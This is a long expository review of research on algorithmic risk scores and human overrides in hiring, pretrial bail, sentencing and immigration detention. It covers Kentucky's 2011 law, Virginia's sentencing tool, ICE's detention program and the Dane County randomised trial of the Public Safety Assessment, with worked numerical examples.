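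The study's main weakness is that its records do not include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly show an exception. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely but still possible.

They also compared workers hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens who had waited stayed about 14 per cent longer than reds hired ahead of them, but only 4 per cent longer than yellows, and the estimate for yellows is too uncertain to rely on. So the evidence against hiring reds ahead of greens is fairly good, but a manager who prefers a particular yellow to a particular green may not be making a mistake.

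The study compares managers with each other, so it cannot show that the best number of exceptions is zero. A manager who makes very few may be saving them for real broken-leg cases, where the manager knows a decisive fact that the tool doesn't account for. The results support limiting exceptions, or talking to the managers who make the most, better than they support banning them.

### Screening applicants the firm knows little about

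A firm that always hires the applicants its algorithm ranks highest will never learn how the others would have performed. Hoffman's data cannot capture this drawback of following a test more closely. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman (2020) built a résumé-screening algorithm that sometimes selects applicants because its predictions about them are uncertain.

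An exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction. Suppose it estimates that a graduate of a familiar university has a 30 per cent chance of getting an offer after an interview, give or take 5 points, and that a graduate of a university the firm has rarely recruited from has a 25 per cent chance, give or take 15. An ordinary algorithm would interview the first applicant, but one that ranks applicants by the top of each range would interview the second (40 against 35) and use the result to improve its later estimates for similar people.

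Li and colleagues tested the idea on records of applications for professional jobs at a large American company. Both the ordinary and the exploring algorithm chose applicants who were more likely to be hired if interviewed than the recruiters' picks were. But the ordinary algorithm selected far fewer black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the exploring one selected a more diverse group. How an algorithm compares with recruiters can therefore depend on whether it is designed to explore. The study is a simulation, and it counts a candidate as good if the company would have hired them, so it still relies on the interviewers' judgement.

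### Which judges improve on a score

Researchers compared New York's judges with an algorithm the judges did not have. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who did have a tool, covering 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The tool was a points system much like the PSA, and it recommended detaining defendants with the top score for new arrests. Judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

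A judge may override a tool because she disagrees with it about a defendant's risk, or because she wants to release more people than the tool's designers did. To isolate the first reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared her results with the results of releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agreed with the tool's ranking and only wanted a different threshold would do as well as the algorithm.

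Some of those 80 would be people she had jailed, so their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated these outcomes from other judges' cases, which the court had assigned almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases show how often people in that group miss hearings or are arrested again. Where no judge had released the whole group, the researchers drew a line through the judges' release rates and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent.

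Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. The 90 per cent figure also appears in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

They also estimated that 69 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random, but this estimate is less reliable than the comparison with the algorithm. Of the people whom judges released, 15.9 per cent missed a hearing or faced a new arrest. The estimated rate if the court had released every defendant is 14.7 per cent. Since the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of those they jailed would have missed a hearing or been arrested again. But the 14.7 per cent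 estimate has a margin of error of about two points. If the true figure were two points higher, the jailed group's rate would be about 20 per cent, and the judges would on average have jailed riskier people than they released. In a version of the analysis that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, which shows that human discretion can improve on a score. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify these judges exactly, so Angelova and colleagues put those who were at least 90 per cent likely to be worse than the algorithm in one group and everyone else in another. The second group therefore probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm.

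The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool equally often and treated the recorded facts in almost the same way. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree had no detectable bearing on which group a judge was in, although former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger one. Angelova and colleagues then repeated Kleinberg's test, which compares judges with a model that copies their decisions. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions and the weaker judges did worse, so private information seems to have helped the stronger group and misled the weaker one.

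The weaker judges were more reluctant than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which strongly predicts risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, which is a better predictor. They also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. Their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

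The stronger judges also ordered pretrial supervision 12.8 points more often and drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 points more often, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. Supervision or treatment may itself prevent a missed hearing, so a judge who orders it may be reducing the defendant's risk rather than predicting it better. The study's measure of skill includes both. Either would help courts, but a better score could replace only the judge's prediction.

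Judges in this city also had little chance to learn anything new at hearings. They usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. Judges who hear from both sides may have better private information. In Dane County's randomised trial, the PSA's recommendations did worse than judges deciding without it.

### When a formula cannot explain the decision

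If judges' decisions mostly follow the recorded facts, private information may affect few of them. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, tried to measure this in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They examined 22,361 cases in which 21 magistrates chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and cash bail. For each magistrate they fitted a small decision tree, a sequence of at most five yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and the type of charge.

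Manchanda and colleagues first removed the cases that no good tree could explain, about 18 per cent of the total. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions. A tree that matches 85 per cent of those matches only about 70 per cent of all decisions, which is still high for a tree with five questions.

The cases they removed are more interesting for the question of private information. Manchanda and colleagues read the files of 100 of them. In every one, the cause was a mistake on a form, a record from another county, or a detail the magistrate had learned that was missing from the data. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Two others faced the same assault charge, and the magistrate released the one whose alleged violence was much less severe. These are sensible reasons to depart from a formula, but the study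 did not look at what defendants did afterwards, so it can't show how often such reasons led to better decisions.

It also found a lot of noise. A magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76 per cent of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or under. Each magistrate seems to follow a rule, but defendants cannot know which rule will apply to them.

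Parole officers in Georgia can override an algorithm's score when deciding how closely to supervise someone who is already free. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people released from 2013 to 2015 whose scores were close to a boundary between supervision levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the score recommended, people were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years. The likelihood of rearrest did not change significantly when officers chose lighter supervision.

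Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers were good at finding people who would benefit from closer attention. They argue that officers chose people who looked riskier, so the true benefit may be even larger. Their data make this doubtful. The people whom officers supervised more strictly had more arrests for violence, but they were also older and had fewer arrests for property and drug offences, and such people are often less likely to be arrested again. The estimated benefit fell from 7.4 points to 5.2 when the study adjusted for more of these differences. The estimate also relies on officers being randomly assigned to parolees, but the officers still chose when to override the tool. The results are consistent with officers using private information well, but also with the simpler explanation that they chose people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

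### One measured outcome

A judge or manager who does badly on the outcome that researchers measured may have been pursuing a different one. This objection is weaker for bail decisions, because the law in New York and in the mid-Atlantic city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still accept a few missed hearings to prevent one violent crime. Angelova and colleagues checked for this by counting only missed hearings, only new arrests, or only violent arrests, and by weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. With the cost weights, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. The simulated gains in New York also included less violent crime.

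Such checks cannot detect an aim that nobody recorded. Suppose a judge releases the mother of a newborn, knowing that she is riskier than someone he jails. The study counts this as a bad prediction, but he predicted correctly and decided that the baby mattered more. He made no mistake about risk, even if the law did not allow him to consider the baby.

Counting arrests also favours the tool, because its makers designed it to predict arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Most of the judges also did worse than the algorithm when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed hearings. This matters because missed hearings depend much less on where the police patrol.

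In hiring, a manager might reasonably prefer someone who works fast for three months to someone who works slowly for six. Hoffman and colleagues could check whether managers' exceptions brought in faster workers for about a quarter of the workforce, whose output per hour was on record. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, so the exceptions probably had little hidden benefit in this job, where people work alone on one repetitive task. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's private information may be worth more in skilled jobs, where neither job tenure nor hourly output is a good measure of whether someone improved a team's work.

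Sentencing is even harder to study this way. A judge may impose a harsher sentence than a risk score suggests because the offence was serious, and researchers cannot tell from the offender's later arrest record whether that was a mistake.

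## What happened when courts adopted risk scores

Researchers can use past decisions to show that a tool would have chosen better than a judge, but judges still make the decisions after a court adopts the tool. To find out whether the tool changes those decisions, researchers look for natural experiments, in which an event outside their control introduces a score or recommendation in some cases but not in similar ones.

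Suppose a new law advises judges to release low-risk defendants, and the release rate in that group rises from 40 to 55 per cent. Some of the rise might have another cause, such as a crowded jail, so researchers subtract the change among high-risk defendants, whom the law did not mention. If their rate rose from 10 to 13 per cent, researchers attribute 12 of the 15 points to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups' release rates would have changed by the same amount without the law.

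Researchers can also compare people just above and just below a cut-off in the score, a method known as regression discontinuity. If the advice changes at 14 points, people who score 13 and 14 are nearly alike, so a sharp difference in how judges treat them probably comes from the advice. With either method, researchers can mistake the effect of something else that changed on the same date, or at the same score, for an effect of the tool. This is a real danger because legislatures often introduce risk tools as part of larger reforms.

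### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The version it introduced in March 2011 was a checklist of twelve questions worth up to 24 points, including 7 for a pending case. Staff converted the total into a level of low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). Within a day of the arrested person's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer told a judge over the phone about the case and the person's level, but not the points. The judge set bail in a few minutes.

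Until June 2011, officers could leave the risk level out of their call to the judge. House Bill 463 then required them to include it and recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reported from her study that release without money bail became 13 percentage points more common in the months after the law took effect. But the number of people who left jail before trial rose only slightly. The two figures can differ because some defendants released without money bail would otherwise have paid it and left jail. Missed hearings and new crimes also increased.

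By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". The effect faded faster in a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that bonds requiring no money rose by 6.5 per cent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

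Kleinberg's simulation for New York showed much larger gains, but it used a more powerful model than Kentucky's checklist and assumed that every judge obeyed it, whereas Kentucky's judges could ignore the checklist. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

Judges also differed in how they responded to risk scores. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac noted in a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society that judges vary widely in how readily they release low-risk defendants. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* argues that whether people in the state stay in jail depends on where they live.

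This variation complicates the evidence on race. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal Online*, reports that after the law took effect, moderate-risk black defendants were less likely to be released than white defendants with the same risk level. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for trends that differed by region. These findings can both be true. If judges in a mostly white county begin releasing many more moderate-risk defendants, while judges in a county with more black defendants change nothing, the statewide racial gap widens even when every judge treats black and white defendants alike. Changing the checklist would do little to close such a gap, because it comes from the second county's judges ignoring the recommendation.

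### Advice without a new prediction

House Bill 463 gave judges advice and also ensured that they heard the risk level. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the advice. She could do so because Kentucky calculated the levels the same way before and after the law. She also excluded offences for which the bill told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, which left about 131,000 cases.

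Before the law, judges did not require money bail in about 31 per cent of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The law recommended against money bail in these cases but not in high-risk ones. By a difference-in-differences estimate, the recommendation raised the share without money bail by 15 percentage points, or about half. Judges still required money bail in more than half of the cases the recommendation covered.

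For a closer comparison, Albright looked at the boundary between moderate and high risk. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), no settled local address (2), an earlier missed hearing (2) and a misdemeanour conviction (2) scores 13, so the law recommends release without money bail. A past felony conviction would add one point, and at 14 the law makes no recommendation.

After the law, defendants just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Besides receiving different recommendations, the lower group was described to judges as "moderate" and the higher group as "high", and defendants with a score of 14, just above the boundary, more often had a felony record. These other differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves about 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.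 Only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so the recommendation raised the rate by roughly 40 per cent.

That figure is too high if some judges were not told the risk levels before June 2011, because the law would then have given them new information as well as advice. Albright estimated how many already heard the levels by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label shifted decisions there by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio implies that judges were already using the level in about 80 per cent of cases. Correcting for the remaining cases reduces the effect of the recommendation to as little as 4.6 points, which gives her estimate of a 30 to 40 per cent increase in marginal cases.

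The range is less certain than it looks because it treats the 80 per cent as exact and ignores chance variation in the other estimates, although it does allow for doubt about how much the word "high" influenced judges. Albright also had less than three months of decisions from before the law. Her simpler check, on people who faced only misdemeanour charges and scored no points, is more persuasive. Any judge would have recognised these people as low-risk without a checklist, yet their chance of avoiding money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

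### The cost of a visible mistake

If judges learned nothing new about these defendants, they must have had another reason to treat them differently. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In her model, the only costs to a judge are costs to their reputation. Let *m* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail gets into trouble, and *B* the blame the judge would then face. Let *d* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *J* the cost to the judge of having jailed them. The judge demands money when

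*mB* > *dJ*.

*B* is usually much larger than *J* because mistaken releases come to light and needless detentions don't. The model also assumes that a judge who required bail money escapes blame even if the defendant pays it and then commits a crime.

As an invented example, let *m* be 20 per cent, *B* 10, *d* 50 per cent and *J* 3. The judge's average penalty is 2 for leniency and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge requires money bail. If the judge can tell critics that the legislature recommended release, *B* might drop to 6. The average penalty for leniency then falls to 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant without money bail, even though the defendant's risk has not changed.

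Some public statements fit this account. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a person who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. A recommendation can protect a lenient official from blame or expose them to it, depending on whether it advised release or detention.

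But Albright did not measure blame, and her results fit other explanations. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect a statute, or because agreeing saved them from giving a reason. The theory also doesn't easily explain the fading that Stevenson found, since the law was still in force in 2016 and should still have protected judges. Perhaps judges found that it protected them less than they had hoped when someone they released was arrested again, or they had complied at first because the law was new. Albright's data cannot show which, because they end in June 2013, when Kentucky was about to change its tool.

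Elections offer a different test because they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing the defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

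This supports the idea that blame affects decisions, since defendants do not become more dangerous as an election approaches. It is weaker evidence that judges were relying on the tool, because a judge who became stricter to please voters would agree with more recommendations to detain even while ignoring them. Rates of misconduct hardly changed, so there is little sign that following the advice more often made the public safer.

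### Prison sentences in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, the state adopted risk assessment to imprison fewer nonviolent offenders and offset the longer terms that violent ones would now serve. Courts began using the scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation of diversion, a punishment other than jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence, though judges could depart from the recommendations in both kinds of cases.

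Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

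Stevenson and Doleac then compared nonviolent offenders with offenders the policy did not cover, before and after it was introduced. Judges had given longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores, and total imprisonment stayed the same. Reoffending should have fallen if prison places had shifted to the people most likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The figures here come from their working paper, but the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment.

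Stevenson and Doleac used the cut-off to compare similar people who did and did not go to prison, and found that prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The tool's weak predictions are therefore a more plausible cause than prison making high scorers more likely to offend after their release, which would have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up. Even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built themselves explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in who reoffended, although it could still sort many offenders into higher and lower risk.

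They also point to the judges' treatment of young offenders. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so the tool gave young people high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider the young less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how much the scores changed young offenders' sentences relative to older offenders', and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation:

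| Change for young offenders relative to older ones | Actual effect | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

So young people were among those who benefited most from overrides. A study that evaluated these overrides only by later arrests would count many of them as errors. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance to jail the young affects bail decisions, and that earlier research has therefore overstated how badly judges predict. Their suspicion is reasonable, but such leniency is harder to defend where the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

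Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for black offenders. Disparities did grow in the courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and judges were more willing to be lenient with high-scoring white offenders than with black offenders who had the same scores.

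A hypothetical example shows how risk scores and judges' overrides can both contribute to a racial gap in imprisonment. Suppose the tool recommends prison for 50 of 100 black offenders and 40 of 100 white offenders. Judges override the recommendation for 10 of the 50 black offenders and 16 of the 40 white offenders, so 40 black and 24 white offenders go to prison. The scores account for 10 percentage points of the 16-point gap, and the overrides account for the other 6, which an audit of the tool alone would miss. Requiring judges to follow every recommendation would still leave a 10-point gap. Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that full compliance in Virginia might have slightly increased racial disparities, though this result was not robust.

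Sex offenders as a group became less likely to go to prison after the tool for them was introduced, and their sentences became shorter, although its designers did not intend this. The tool could only recommend longer sentences, and offenders just above the cut-off did get sentences 34 per cent longer than those just below it. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score may have given them a second opinion to cite if a lenient sentence went wrong. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whose case featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. It resembles Albright's account, except that the protection came from the score rather than a recommendation, because the tool never recommended leniency. The judges may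 instead have concluded that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, although a score that only ranks offenders against each other gives little basis for that conclusion.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers decide whether to detain migrants while their cases proceed. Like bail judges, they consider the risks of flight and harm to the public, but they answer to supervisors. Since 2012 they have received recommendations from a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained access to its algorithm and concluded in *Manipulating Risk* that it reflected political preferences about enforcement more than risk.

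Before 5 June 2017, ICE's risk assessment program could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On that day, ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, and the program began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions on either side of that date. The share of people ICE released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent.

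The program now recommended detention for people it would earlier have recommended releasing. Officers could have kept to their old standards by overriding it more often, but they did so only slightly more. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the program's recommendation.

Hausman found that before the change, officers rejected the program's advice to release well over half the time but almost never rejected its advice to detain. The new settings therefore pushed them in a direction they already favoured. ICE changed how the program scored flight risk at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of removing the recommendation. Kentucky is therefore better evidence that a recommendation has an effect of its own, while ICE's experience is more informative about what happens when the people receiving the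 advice have little independence.

### Defaults, time and supervision

If people simply distrusted algorithms, they would reject lenient and harsh advice about equally often. They don't, as the override rates that Hausman compares make clear:

| Who decided | Overrode lenient advice | Overrode harsh advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city | 12% | More than half |
| Sentencing judges in Virginia | 57% | 27% |
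| ICE officers before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |

Much of the difference probably depends on where the designers set the cut-off. Kentucky's legislature recommended leniency for 90 per cent of defendants when judges were granting it to 32 per cent. To match the judges' existing practice, it would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. Judges who often override the advice may therefore be rejecting the policy behind it, and a high override rate is weak evidence of whether they believe the scores. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations up to 66 per cent of the time.

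A recommendation also sets a default, and people may depart from it less often when doing so takes more work. In Kentucky, it took very little. Stevenson and Doleac argue that risk assessment is a poor way to carry out reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from it, and the return to old habits in Kentucky and Texas supports their argument. A stricter requirement, such as written reasons reviewed by a senior judge, might have made the change last longer, but it would also have discouraged overrides based on good private information.

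None of these studies varied the number of cases each person handled, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of workload. Kentucky's judges had a few minutes per call both before and after the law, so time pressure alone cannot explain why their decisions changed, though it could still have increased the appeal of a ready-made answer. The same may be true at ICE, since its parent department arrests as many as 500,000 migrants a year.

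Supervision probably explains part of the contrast between ICE officers and judges. An officer who releases someone against the program's advice needs a superior to let the decision stand, while a judge needs only to state a reason. Hausman suggests that officers may almost never have overridden advice to detain because they lacked independence, and he knows of no court where judges were as reluctant to override such advice. However, the evidence comes from a few American jurisdictions and from tools that reduced a short list of facts to a category. It is unclear whether a judge could shift as much blame to a newer system that gave written reasons, since critics could ask why the judge found them convincing.

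Supervisors can also use a tool to change policy without announcing it. Kentucky's legislators had to pass their recommendation as a public law, which voters could read and judges could openly resist. ICE, however, halved its release rate by changing a program's settings, and the program's method was not public until Evans and Koulish described it three years later.

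## A randomised trial of risk scores in a bail court

Kentucky's law and ICE's new settings each changed several things at once, so it was hard to tell what effect the advice itself had. A randomised trial avoids that problem by assigning the advice to cases at random. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe it as the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

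### The hearings

The judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of first-appearance hearings and decided without them in the rest. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer saw the scores whenever the judge did, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report.

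Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing from May 2018. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had already missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, and the public defender asked for a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. Brian Asmus, the court commissioner acting as judge, thought the decision was close and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which recommended the signature bond. The man came to court about two months later with no new crimes on his record, but PBS Wisconsin reported that he broke his promise in October.

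Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. About 25 per cent of the defendants were linked to a new offence, 18 per cent missed a hearing and 5 per cent were linked to a new violent offence. The choices of the judge and the PSA compare as follows, using the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' preprint:

| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
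|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Without the score, the judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in slightly over 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the score raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points.

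The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in about 75 per cent of cases when the judge saw the PSA and about 70 per cent when they did not, so seeing it accounts for very little of the agreement. A court that showed the PSA at every hearing would have only the first figure, and could mistake it for the rate at which the judge followed the tool. It could misread disagreements as overrides in the same way. When the judge saw the PSA, they departed from 48 per cent of its recommendations for cash bail and 11 per cent of its recommendations for a signature bond, but without it they still disagreed with 57 per cent and 15 per cent. Cash bail was about as common with the PSA (25.2 per cent) as without it (25.6 per cent), because the changes towards and away from cash bail nearly cancelled out.

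### Measuring mistakes that nobody can see

In this trial, a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits an offence, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Selective labels hide the false positives, but random assignment still lets researchers work out how the score changes both:

1. Chance decides who is in each group, so both groups should contain about the same share of harmless people, meaning those who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond.
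2. Each harmless person gets either a signature bond, which is a correct decision that researchers can see, or cash bail, which is a false positive they can't see.
3. If more harmless people get signature bonds when the judge has the score, then the number of false positives must have fallen by the same amount.

Here is an invented example, in which *n* is the unknown number of harmless people in each group of 1,000:

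| | Score withheld | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence (false negative) | 150 | 135 | −15 |
| Signature bond, no new offence (correct) | 600 | 605 | +5 |
| Cash bail for a harmless person (false positive) | *n* − 600 | *n* − 605 | −5 |
| **Total mistakes** | *n* − 450 | *n* − 470 | **−20** |

The score prevents 20 mistakes whatever *n* is, so researchers can decide whether it helps without knowing how many mistakes the judge makes in total.

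The calculation assumes that showing the score affects the defendant only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. This was probably not entirely true in Dane County. Asmus mentioned the PSA in open court, so at least one defendant knew about it. The PSA's local formula also recommends a level of supervision. If people on signature bonds got closer supervision when the judge saw the score, they might commit fewer offences, and the judge would seem to have chosen better. These problems could have made the tool look better or worse than it was, but they would exactly cancel out a large effect only by coincidence.

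### No gain in accuracy

The PSA did not significantly change the judge's total mistakes, false positives or false negatives. This was also true for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately, and when Ben-Michael and colleagues counted missed hearings or violent offences instead.

The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Suppose the score changes the judge's decision in 6 of every 100 hearings, and the new decision is right in 4 of them. The judge then makes 2 fewer mistakes per 100 hearings, a difference that is hard to detect with fewer than 1,000 cases in each group. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used interim data from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and they present their results as an illustration of their method.

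In the final report, which covers the whole trial, Griffin and colleagues also found little benefit. The scores moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, for example, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when the judge did not. Most of that difference came from people who had to post bail of $500 or less instead. But 28 per cent of all defendants in the group with scores committed a new offence, compared with 27 per cent in the group without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

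Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations but are sure of neither. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed hearings at surprisingly similar rates. Bail decisions may also have had little effect on what defendants did. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a perfectly accurate score could not have reduced crime much by improving those decisions.

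The county ended randomisation four years before the final report. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

### The PSA without a judge

The PSA never set bail on its own in the trial so, because of selective labels, the data can give only a range for the difference between the PSA and the judge.

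Suppose 1,000 defendants appear before a judge who hasn't seen the score. The judge's decision matches the PSA's recommendation for 700 of them, so the two are equally accurate in those cases. The judge gives signature bonds to 200 people who would have needed cash bail under the PSA. Of these, 60 commit an offence and 140 don't, so following the PSA would have prevented 60 false negatives and caused 140 false positives.

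The judge requires cash bail from the remaining 100, whom the PSA would have released on a signature bond. Nobody knows whether they would have offended on a signature bond. If none would have, the PSA would have avoided 100 of the judge's false positives, leaving it with 40 more false positives than the judge and 60 fewer false negatives. If all would have, it would have 140 more false positives and 40 more false negatives. So in this example the PSA would certainly require needless bail more often than the judge, but it could make anywhere from 20 fewer to 180 more mistakes in total.

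Ben-Michael and colleagues found much the same pattern. Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. For non-white defendants, the PSA also made significantly more total errors when the outcome was any new offence.

The PSA also made more mistakes about violent offences, but this is weak evidence against the tool. Only 5 per cent of defendants were linked to a violent offence, so nearly all cash bail counts as a false positive on this measure. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36 per cent of defendants, while the judge required it from about 25 per cent, so the judge would have had far fewer false positives even if both were equally good at predicting violence.

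The same method works for any tool whose choices researchers can compute afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Its choices would also have imposed much more needless bail than the judge's did, in every group they examined. This is a reason not to ask a general-purpose model to set bail from a checklist. But Llama 3 was not given the police affidavit or the lawyers' arguments, and much stronger models now exist, so the result does not show how a newer model would do with the full file.

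### The loss ratio

Counting mistakes treats a false positive as exactly as bad as a false negative. To relax this, Ben-Michael and colleagues use a loss ratio, ℓ, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative:

total loss = false negatives + ℓ × false positives

If needless cash bail is twice as bad as an offence by someone on a signature bond, ℓ is 2. In the invented example, the comparison depends on both ℓ and the 100 people whose behaviour is unknown:

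| Harmless people among the 100 | Extra false positives under the PSA | Extra false negatives under the PSA | Extra loss if ℓ = 1 | Extra loss if ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | −60 | −20 | 20 |
| 50 | 90 | −10 | 80 | 170 |
| 0 | 140 | 40 | 180 | 320 |

When ℓ is 1, either the judge or the PSA could be better. When ℓ is 2, the judge is better however the 100 would have behaved. This holds whenever ℓ is above 1.5, because at 1.5 the 40 extra false positives in the top row add as much loss as the PSA avoids by preventing 60 false negatives.

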